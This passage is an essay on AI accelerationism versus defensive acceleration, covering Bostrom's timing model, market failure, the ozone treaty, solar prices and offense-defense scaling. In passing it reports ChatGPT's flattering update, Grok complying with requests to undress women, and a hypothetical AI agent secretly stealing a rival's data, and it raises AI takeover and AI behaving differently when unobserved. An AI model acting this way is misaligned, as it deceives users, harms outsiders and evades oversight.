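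Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. In August 2025, he reported an error in the code for his table of best pauses, and the corrected results favor a pause in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for moving soon

More than two decades after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of people now alive and came much closer to Andreessen. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now, instead of never, would increase average life expectancy if

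(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Since developers can also wait, Bostrom spends most of the paper on how long they should. If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about eight months. At an initial risk of 50 percent it is 9.4 years, and at 5 percent there is no reason to wait. His formula is

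best wait = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch.

The short waits depend on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5 percent because a constant rate of 2.5 percent gives people 40 more years on average. But it would also mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. The real number, based on Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, is 62 million, or about 0.75 percent of the population. It is lower because most people alive today are fairly young. With that rate in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but eight months is much too short.

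Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He thinks developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then be ready to pause before using it widely, because safety researchers will learn most once they can study the real system. He also warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

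A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expects people to ignore that caveat and quote the paper as general support for acceleration. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he finds in the paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances. Still, Bostrom offers Andreessen's supporters a much better argument than the manifesto does, because he allows for a serious risk of extinction and compares it with the deaths that delay would cause.

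### The precautionary principle and nuclear power

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with uncertain dangers. In the mild version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, uncertainty is not a good reason to put off affordable protection against serious harm. A strict version forbids a new technology until somebody proves it safe.

Andreessen argues against something like the strict version of the precautionary principle. He calls the principle "deeply immoral" and claims it would have prevented nearly all progress since humans first used fire. His main example is nuclear power. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country ended up with about 100. Andreessen considers this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

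The example is strong because coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution. People who blocked reactors because of what might go wrong often left more dangerous coal plants running.

Andreessen overstates the precautionary principle's role in stopping nuclear power. He claims its inventors meant to stop nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. American utilities were also canceling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

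The comparison between nuclear power and AI is also limited because engineers elsewhere learned from the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl and improved their own reactors, but an AI takeover might leave nobody to learn from it. A person can therefore think regulators were much too cautious about nuclear power and still want more caution about AI.

Critics have attacked Andreessen's wider hostility to caution. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) points out that he listed "risk management" among the names for a demoralization campaign while witnesses at Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud trial were describing what happened without it at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This shows the manifesto is careless, but a supporter could drop the phrase and keep the rest.

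In the June essay, Andreessen argues that people always fear new inventions, relying on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about technologies such as electric light and radio. Jacobs raises a more serious problem by asking whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm, and where those people are in the archive. A collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false unless Andreessen also counts the warnings that proved right, such as those of doctors who objected to leaded gasoline in the 1920s.

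Andreessen warns that once a government can restrict even the worst speech, wider censorship is "an inevitability", and he expects rules about what AI may say to expand in the same way. He can't prove this, but he wants to stop the rules now because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, which is the same reason other people give for slowing AI down.

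## November 2023: whether markets select safe technologies

Six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin argued in *My techno-optimism* that "maximize profit" will not by itself lead to the technologies people want. He agrees with Andreessen that version N+1 of a civilization's technology often fixes the problems caused by version N, but he thinks this happens only when people set out to fix them. His examples are the ozone layer, city smog and solar power, and in each he credits deliberate efforts by governments, scientists, philanthropists and businesses rather than the techno-capital machine.

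### Two AI products

A market can select the worse technology even if nobody in it makes a mistake. For example, two companies might sell AI products that serve buyers equally well. Product A is cheap to run but easy for scammers to misuse. Product B has better safeguards, which cost its maker money.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's profit | 10 | 6 |
| Harm to outsiders | 30 | 2 |
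| Maker's profit after paying for the harm | −20 | 4 |

Investors will fund A because it earns more. If makers had to pay for the harm, A would lose 20, B would gain 4, and the same investors would fund B.

A government can steer the market toward B even if it badly underestimates the harm. If makers paid for only 15 percent of the harm, A would earn 5.5 and B would earn 5.7.

Making companies pay for harm works much less well for rare disasters, and not at all for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay. Suppose A carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing 30,000, and B a 1 in 1,000 chance of one costing 2,000. The average harm is still 30 for A and 2 for B. But if each company is worth 500, it can pay no more than that before going bankrupt, so the risk costs either company only 0.5 on average. A is then the better investment again, by 9.5 to 5.5.

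### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a safety improvement. Companies began using them in refrigerators in 1928 to replace coolants that were poisonous or could catch fire. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs might destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes how companies responded. DuPont took CFCs out of its spray products because it worried about its public image, which is how Andreessen would expect a market to work. This was easy because a pump could replace the spray can, but refrigerators and air conditioners needed new chemicals. Some manufacturers started looking for them in the late 1970s and gave up around 1981, when they estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little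 sign of regulation.

In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban. Within a decade of the signing, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80 percent.

To test whether the treaty caused the inventions, Dugoua compared the number of patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. By this measure, the treaty increased patents on substitutes by 400 percent. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the other chemicals, gives an increase of 135 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates are large.

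She also tested two other explanations. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes until the treaty made them profitable, patents should have jumped immediately after 1987 and then dropped back, but they rose gradually. If pressure from shoppers had caused the increase, patents should have risen mainly for chemicals in consumer goods, but they rose about as much for other chemicals.

This is strong evidence for Buterin's view, although markets also contributed a great deal. Governments decided to phase out CFCs, but companies competing for profit developed the replacements, and businesses received more than 96 percent of the patents.

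The repair has lasted. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that the WMO's head expects a full recovery within decades (Wang, 2026).

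Protecting the ozone layer has also required continued work. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery.

### London's smog

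London's coal smoke is weaker evidence for Buterin's argument. In December 1952, five days of smog killed about 4,000 people by early official estimates, and perhaps 12,000 by later ones. The Clean Air Act of 1956 allowed councils to ban smoke from whole districts and paid households most of the cost of replacing their fireplaces, and London's air is now far cleaner.

But as Buterin himself points out, the air was even worse in the late 19th century. Pollution had therefore been falling for decades before Parliament passed the Act, partly because many households chose gas and electricity when they tired of carrying coal and cleaning up ash. Cheap natural gas from the North Sea later gave households another reason to switch.

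People had much stronger private reasons to want a cleaner living room than a cleaner chimney. In a city of a million coal fires, a family that replaced its own would pay the whole cost and improve the air outside by about a millionth. Every family could want clean air and still rationally keep burning coal. The Act solved this by making whole districts change together.

China is a better test because its air improved quickly, which rarely happens through rising incomes alone. Buterin recalls that smog there in 2014 was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more, but that by 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. The government announced a national plan against air pollution in 2013, and fine-particle pollution fell by roughly 40 percent over the next seven years while the economy kept growing.

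### The fall in solar prices

Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019, adjusted for inflation. Buterin attributes the drop to decades of concern about climate change, which motivated engineers and persuaded companies and governments to fund their research. An accelerationist could instead credit mass production and competition between manufacturers.

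The energy researcher Gregory Nemet attributed 43 percent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30 percent to more efficient panels and 12 percent to cheaper silicon. Companies build larger factories when they expect to sell more, so the biggest share came from a growing market. But universities, rather than manufacturers, made most of the record-breaking improvements in efficiency.

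In 2018, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik extended the analysis to 2012 and credited about 60 percent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, such as subsidies for people who installed panels. Public and private research was the most important cause over the whole period, but after 2001 larger factories mattered nearly as much.

Because the policies worked through the market, these figures don't neatly separate the effects of government from those of the market. Germany, for example, guaranteed a high price to anyone who supplied solar power to the grid. That brought in buyers, and their orders paid for factories and company research that made panels cheaper for everyone else. Without the subsidies, manufacturers would still have sold panels for satellites and remote cabins, but the industry would have been much smaller.

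Solar power also gives accelerationists a good example of government failure. The United States guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a maker of cylindrical panels, and the company went bankrupt in 2011. Germany's policy was expensive too, but it didn't require officials to guess which design would succeed.

Buterin's three cases are all successes, so they can't show how often deliberate effort works. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) looks for cases in which policy and new technology cut harm per unit of output by at least 70 percent within 25 years. Its preliminary list of successes includes CFCs, leaded gasoline and sulfur dioxide in the cities of rich countries. The failures include methane from livestock, microplastics and PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in nonstick pans and firefighting foam. Deliberate effort may be necessary for such reductions, but it isn't always enough.

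### Why research follows the existing market

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the idea that profits determine which technologies researchers improve. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built an influential model of it. Their economy makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power, and scientists work on whichever offers more profit. Leaving aside differences in how often research succeeds,

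profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = price effect × market size effect × productivity effect

The price effect draws scientists to the input that sells for more, which is usually the less developed one. The market size effect draws them to the larger industry, where more people will use an improved machine. The productivity effect draws them to the technology that is already ahead, because they can build on earlier work. If coal is ahead and solar can easily replace it, the last two effects outweigh the first, and scientists keep improving coal.

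The strength of this pull depends on the elasticity of substitution (ε), which measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs. At an elasticity of 3, a 1 percent rise in the relative price of coal power reduces its use relative to solar by about 3 percent. Without any policy, the profit ratio is approximately

(clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where α is the share of an input's production cost that goes to machines. Suppose α is one third, ε is 3 and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one. Then the exponent is 4/3, and clean research earns only about 40 percent as much as dirty research. Scientists choose dirty research, the gap widens, and clean research becomes even less attractive. In the model, this continues until the environment collapses.

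A large enough subsidy can reverse the process. Suppose a technology improves by 2 percent a year while scientists are working on it and otherwise stays the same. If the subsidy moves all the scientists to clean research, the clean technology will catch up in about 35 years. After that, clean research is more profitable and the government can end the subsidy. If the government waits 10 years before starting, the dirty technology will be further ahead and the subsidy will have to last about 45 years.

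A temporary subsidy is enough only if the environment can survive the transition and the two inputs are strong substitutes (ε of at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in this example). If ε is between 1 and 1.5, progress in clean technology also increases demand for the dirty input, so governments have to regulate it permanently. If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and only an end to growth can prevent disaster. Even where a temporary subsidy is enough, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining research subsidies with a pollution tax, because a tax alone would have to be needlessly high.

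Research outside the model supports much of this. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) finds that a company's past choices between green and dirty innovation influence its later ones.

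The evidence on market size is less consistent. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) found that in American manufacturing, growth in existing knowledge led to more innovation, while growth in demand did not. If that also holds for AI, a government that wants safer systems might do better to fund safety research than to subsidize purchases of safe products.

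How long a government would have to intervene in AI depends on whether safe systems can fully replace dangerous ones. A customer service chatbot that refuses to help scammers can do everything a shop needs, so temporary intervention might be enough to make such chatbots standard. But if the most useful AI is always the kind that acts for long periods without supervision, customers will keep wanting the riskier product, and the rules will have to stay. Even a well-designed subsidy will be too late if AI takes over before the safer technology catches up.

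### The accelerationist replies

Accelerationists can point out that customers already pay for a lot of safety. A company won't buy an AI that ignores instructions or makes up figures in the company's accounts. In 2022, OpenAI made GPT-3 follow instructions better by training it on human feedback, a method that AI safety researchers had helped develop. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Safety research had made the product more valuable without any government requiring it.

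But an AI can be reliable for its owner and dangerous for other people. If an AI sales agent secretly breaks into a competitor's customer list, its owner might be pleased with the results.

Reputation can protect outsiders too, if customers care about them. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) studied the patents of 7,060 companies in the car industry across 25 countries. Companies whose customers cared more about the environment developed more clean technology, especially where competition was strong. Plausible increases in both environmental concern and competition could encourage clean innovation as much as a large rise in fuel prices.

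This is good evidence against a strict reading of Buterin's claim about profit. In the example of the two AI products, B would earn 11 and beat A if its buyers were willing to pay 5 more to avoid harming other people. Buterin might answer that he includes public discussion and culture among the deliberate forces that guide technology. If so, he and the accelerationists disagree less about markets than their slogans suggest. But buyers can't easily find out whether an AI will behave the same way when nobody is watching, whereas they can look up a car's fuel economy before they choose it.

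Another reply is that regulators don't know enough to choose technologies. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu takes this seriously and mentions many failed attempts by governments to choose winning technologies. He thinks competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment. But he argues that the market can systematically reward the wrong things. In the 2010s, Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, despite little evidence that the supplements worked.

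Acemoglu proposes that governments correct distortions they can measure. To set a carbon tax, officials must estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but they don't need to know whether solar, wind or nuclear power will replace coal. He treats unusually high profit margins as another such distortion. Drugs that treat advanced disease seem to have higher margins than prevention does, so they attract too much research. His example is a melanoma drug that cost $120,000 and extended life by about four months.

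This works better for carbon than for AI. Engineers can measure the carbon dioxide from a power station, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a new AI model adds to the risk of a takeover. The objection that regulators lack knowledge is therefore stronger for AI than for any of Buterin's three cases. It is weaker for everyday harms such as fraud, where victims and police can count the losses.

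Rules can also protect large companies from competition, as Andreessen warned. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Dugoua quotes, argues that the Montreal Protocol was largely in the interest of American manufacturers because they had already begun switching to alternatives. Dugoua's patent counts suggest that they still had most of the research to do. But even if Sunstein is right that the treaty served manufacturers' interests, it still helped save the ozone layer.

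The danger to competition depends on how governments write the rule. A fixed cost, such as a license fee, falls hardest on startups. A charge for harm burdens them much less, because they have fewer users and so usually cause less harm. But such a charge comes after the harm, so it works better for fraud than for catastrophes.

### How AI companies behaved in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that it praised terrible ideas. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favored agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because ordinary users in its trials seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update within days, after widespread mockery.

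Both defensive and effective accelerationists can use this case. OpenAI created the problem by pursuing popularity, then fixed it much faster than a regulator could have because it feared embarrassment. But the fix was quick because anyone with a ChatGPT account could see what was wrong.

The market helped less when the victims were not customers. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok often complied. The women could not put pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription, so governments had to do it for them. X first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. It promised to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and the British regulator had opened an investigation. In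 the same month, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion.

Competition can also weaken a company's own safety rules. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to disclose any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. This policy is reasonable for a company that fears strict requirements would lose it customers without making the world safer. But it also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are.

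Anthropic is the best commercial evidence on the other side. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against helping people make biological and chemical weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. These protections cost money and mostly benefit outsiders. Two months later, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that the company had 32 percent of the business market for language models, compared with 25 percent for OpenAI. Many customers chose Claude because it was good at programming, so the figures don't show that safety won the sales, only that a company could spend heavily on safety and still lead the market.

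Companies seem to do least about the largest risks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. In 2026, the heads of several leading laboratories called for a slowdown that would apply to all of them. They would have less need for a common rule if caution were profitable for each company on its own, although a company that stood to profit from the rule would also ask for it.

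### The correction Buterin leaves open

Two days after Buterin published his essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) but noticed a large gap. If profit doesn't lead to the right technologies, somebody has to change what is profitable, and Buterin doesn't explain how. He encourages developers to build profitable things and to be more selective about what they build. Nielsen considers this mainly an appeal to people's values, which may not be enough.

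Safety is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. If a laboratory spends $100 million on a method for detecting deceptive AI and publishes it, every competitor can use the method for free. The laboratory pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it will probably do less of this research than the world needs, even if its staff care deeply about safety.

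Nielsen gives the example of the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created, much as Nordhaus found for innovators in general. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. This conclusion is awkward for people who distrust drug companies, but it follows from Buterin's goals. Pandemic defense is near the top of his list, and investors will put more money into it if the last people who succeeded became rich.

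Nielsen mentions a carbon price as a model for correcting the market, and suggests in a footnote that governments could tax the harms AI does and perhaps use the money for a basic income. The tax would discourage product A, while larger rewards for vaccines would encourage defensive work. Buterin needs both kinds of correction because he wants less of some technologies and more of others.

Buterin filled part of the gap in January 2025 with a sequel that discussed AI regulation, including legal liability, and ways to fund public goods. In *The political economy of d/acc*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, the economist Eli Dourado (2024) had already argued that people have often provided public goods privately. Private funding would appeal to accelerationists because no government has to choose the projects. It can pay for an air filter or a safety tool, but it can't make the maker of product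 A pay for the harm the product does.

Nielsen is most concerned about technologies that no market correction could make safe. He calls them "recipes for ruin", meaning inventions that could destroy civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. The treaty to protect the ozone layer came 13 years after the first warning, and the layer will take decades more to recover. If a recipe for ruin exists, people may not get that much time between version N and version N+1.

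## November 2023: whether direction matters as much as speed

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin writes that "not just magnitude but also direction matters." He disagrees with the argument that, even if markets sometimes select dangerous technologies, everything should go faster because a growing civilization will soon invent a remedy for whatever goes wrong. He describes opponents of technology as seeing safety behind them and dystopia ahead, and accelerationists as seeing danger behind them and utopia ahead. He also sees danger behind, but several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

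Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, described the dispute as one about the order in which to develop technologies. Nearly everyone involved wants technologies A, B and C eventually, but they disagree about whether people need to finish A first to make B safe.

### Why Buterin prefers technologies that favor defense

Defensive technology saves lives and property directly, but Buterin thinks people underrate its political benefit. Where attack is easy, people need somebody powerful to find and stop attackers, and a protector that strong can also oppress them. Better defense makes people less dependent on such a protector. If computers are secure, for example, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers.

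Buterin learned how hard it is for a group to deal with harm fairly when he advised Gitcoin Grants, a program in which many small donations determine how a larger fund is divided among projects. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom many donors considered harmful, so he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, an idea many people hated. He concluded that groups are much better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. An air filter avoids this problem because using it doesn't require a group to judge anyone.

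His main historical example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to mountains, which make it hard to invade. He says people on the flat Eurasian steppe, where horsemen could attack from any direction, had to conquer or be conquered, and he thinks those conditions favored tyranny. He wants technology to make the rest of the world easier to defend, as mountains do for Switzerland.

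These examples support only part of his argument. Mountains help a society keep its government, but they don't make that government good. Afghanistan's mountains helped its fighters outlast the Soviet and American armies, and the Taliban now rule there. Mongolia, the heart of the old steppe empire, has held competitive elections since 1990. Even in Switzerland, the army planned in 1940 to retreat into the Alps, leaving most of the population undefended, and the country also protected itself by trading with Germany.

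Buterin's less famous example, the highlands of Southeast Asia that scholars call Zomia, is better. Hill peoples there used the terrain to stay out of reach of the lowland states, so the mountains protected people from governments, as encryption can, and not just governments from each other.

A partial shift toward defense could also make matters worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to deter each other and their wars are long and costly. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick, so a slight shift toward defense could leave both states worse off. The model covers rival states, so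 it doesn't apply to an air filter that protects people from flu.

### Differential technology development

Buterin refers readers to a group of mostly Oxford researchers for the details of differential technology development. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues built on an idea of Bostrom's. They want governments, funders and companies to influence the order in which inventions arrive. Their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, defines four kinds of technology. The examples in the table are illustrative.

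| Kind | Effect | Climate example | Pandemic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | coal power | methods for making viruses spread more easily |
| Safety | modifies the risky technology to make it less harmful | carbon capture at a power station | DNA synthesis machines that refuse dangerous orders |
| Defensive | reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | sea walls | air filters and masks |
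| Substitute | provides similar benefits with less risk | solar power | gene therapy that doesn't use engineered viruses |

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if they all arrive eventually. In the companion chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of the 2022 co-authors, points out that people could have invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans. If they had, vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

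Differential technology development is useful only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They also think the principle can help late in the spread of a harmful technology, as clean energy did after more than a century of burning coal.

Jonas Sandbrink applied the idea to biology in Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*. He asked whether scientists can put off developing the ability to create pandemics until the world can reliably contain them. For example, finding a dangerous virus in wild animals could help officials keep people away from the animals that carry it. But to convince anyone of the danger, scientists would have to publish the virus's genetic sequence, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, estimates that tens of thousands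 of people could then build it.

Esvelt compares the two risks with rough numbers. Nature probably contains hundreds of viruses capable of causing a pandemic, so he gives any one of them about a 1 in 100 chance of doing so this century. Discovering that virus would therefore prevent at most about 0.01 pandemics on average. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody builds and releases the virus, publishing its sequence would cause about one pandemic over the century, or 100 times as many as the discovery could prevent.

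The 1 percent is a guess. But on these assumptions, publication would be worthwhile only if the chance of misuse were below 1 in 10,000 a year, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. Research on masks and early detection would help against the same virus without revealing how to make it.

### The case that speed is protective

A serious accelerationist reply is that growth itself protects people. In January 2010, an earthquake in Haiti killed more than 100,000 people. Six weeks later, an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed about 500 people, partly because Chile could afford sturdier buildings. A rich society has more to spend on whatever disaster comes next, even if nobody predicted it. But Chile had also enforced strict building codes, which directed some of its wealth toward earthquake safety.

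Effective accelerationists can also argue that nobody knows in advance which research will matter. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games, and they later became the main hardware for AI. A committee sorting technologies into safe and dangerous in 1999 would have had no reason to worry about these chips.

How much speed helps depends on the kind of danger. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates state risks, which continue for as long as the world is vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a particular change. Suppose natural pandemics carry a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe until people develop good defenses. The total risk is about 40 percent if that takes 50 years, but about 22 percent if faster growth shortens the wait to 25 years.

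Suppose the danger comes from five new inventions, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. The total risk is about 23 percent whether they arrive over 50 years or 25, and it will be higher if haste leaves less time to prepare. Faster technological progress is therefore a good response to asteroids and natural diseases but a poor one to AI takeover, where the danger comes mainly from the invention itself.

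Covid provided evidence for both views. Companies produced vaccines faster than almost anyone had expected, partly because scientists had spent decades researching mRNA for other uses, and accelerationists can fairly credit general progress for that. But in the 2024 interview, Buterin complained that hardly anyone was installing the air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps that experts agree would help. He estimated that many such defenses need at most $5 billion of public money and no coercion. The technology already existed, so a faster economy would not necessarily have got it installed.

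According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that attack and defense in computing and biology have both improved enormously over the past century, but the balance between them has changed little. If that pattern continues, there is less need to favor defense, which supports the accelerationist case.

Part of Tabarrok's evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict, but *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that such deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it much easier to destroy a city than to protect one, yet no direct war between great powers since 1945 has killed on the scale of the world wars. A graph of deaths would make this shift toward offense look like an improvement in defense. A long record of stability is also only limited reassurance if a single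 exception could be fatal.

### What happens when both sides invest more

The accelerationist argument assumes that defense will keep up as both attackers and defenders become more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied when this is true. Their clearest example is the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't.

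Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, the defender finds and fixes D, and each searches at random. The attacker is then left with, on average,

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
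| 100 | 0 |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, further searching helps the defender, who misses fewer and fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along a whole border protects far more than twice as well as a wall along half of it, which is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940.

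They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it, as a patch makes a flaw useless.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- Until then, the attacker can find gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds to some degree if it gets through anywhere.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target and a ship fires one at each incoming missile, 2 out of 10 missiles get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth on both sides to keep favoring the attacker. They think defense against drone swarms might eventually catch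 up, because drones can coordinate and hover around a target.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest why Buterin emphasizes clean air so much. A vaccine usually protects against one virus or a few related ones, and an attacker could choose among a great many. Good filtration works against almost anything that spreads through the air, so a society could plausibly defend that entire route of attack.

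The model supports accelerationists on one point, since enough growth on both sides can eventually make people safer, but it gives more support to Buterin. If both sides improve from 10 flaws to 30, the attacker's total rises from 9 to 21. If only the defender improves, it falls to 7. Directed progress helps more even beyond the halfway point, where general progress also helps. Raising both sides from 50 to 70 cuts the total from 25 to 21, while raising only the defender cuts it to 15.

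The eventual safety also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The model assumes a fixed number of flaws, but AI also writes new software. If the program grows to 200 flaws while both sides improve enough to find 100, the attacker ends up with 50, twice as many as before. But two automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would, which would help the defender.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also stresses that the hopeful result assumes companies will invest in security. If the attacker finds 90 of the 100 flaws and a careless company finds 10, the attacker has 81 to use. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, therefore wants supporters to plan how defenders will get and use a new technology, as well as how to invent it.

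*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It set AI agents against each other in hacking contests where they had to break into opponents' systems while keeping their own running. Under these rules, it found no statistically significant difference between success in attack and in defense. A larger experiment might still find a difference, and real defenders are often slower than contestants. Hospitals, for example, can take a long time to install a patch.

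### Technologies that serve both attack and defense

The hardest problem for Buterin is that people often can't improve defense without also improving offense. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of an AI that tests a computer system by trying to break into it. The system's owner can use it to find and fix weaknesses, but a criminal can use it to find and exploit the same ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that work on AI defenses may speed up attacks, and cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biology.

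Even vaccine research, which is near the top of Buterin's list, has this problem. Sandbrink explains that scientists increasingly engineer viruses to develop vaccines and gene therapies, and that some of their methods would also work on a dangerous virus. The Soviet weapons program sought this kind of transfer, testing genetic changes on a harmless relative of smallpox so that it could apply them to smallpox itself.

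Buterin replies that unclear cases don't invalidate a principle. People disagree about whether taxes reduce freedom or the services they fund increase it, but few conclude that freedom is a useless idea. He expects some technologies to fall on both sides of the line, or to play different roles at different times, and treats this as a reason to understand the principle better.

This is a good answer for air filters and nerve gas, which are easy to classify. It is a weaker answer for AI, because the most important product is a general-purpose system that can help with nearly anything and is therefore hard to classify.

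A technology's particular features are a better guide than its general purpose to whether it favors defense. Esvelt is best known for proposing the gene drive, a way to spread an edited gene through a whole wild species. He thinks gene drives favor defense, alarming as they sound, because they spread only over generations, are easy to detect in genetic data, and can be overwritten by a second drive. A new airborne virus has none of these features. The Omicron variant of Covid infected more than a quarter of Americans within 100 days of scientists sequencing it, too fast for anyone to design, make and distribute a new vaccine.

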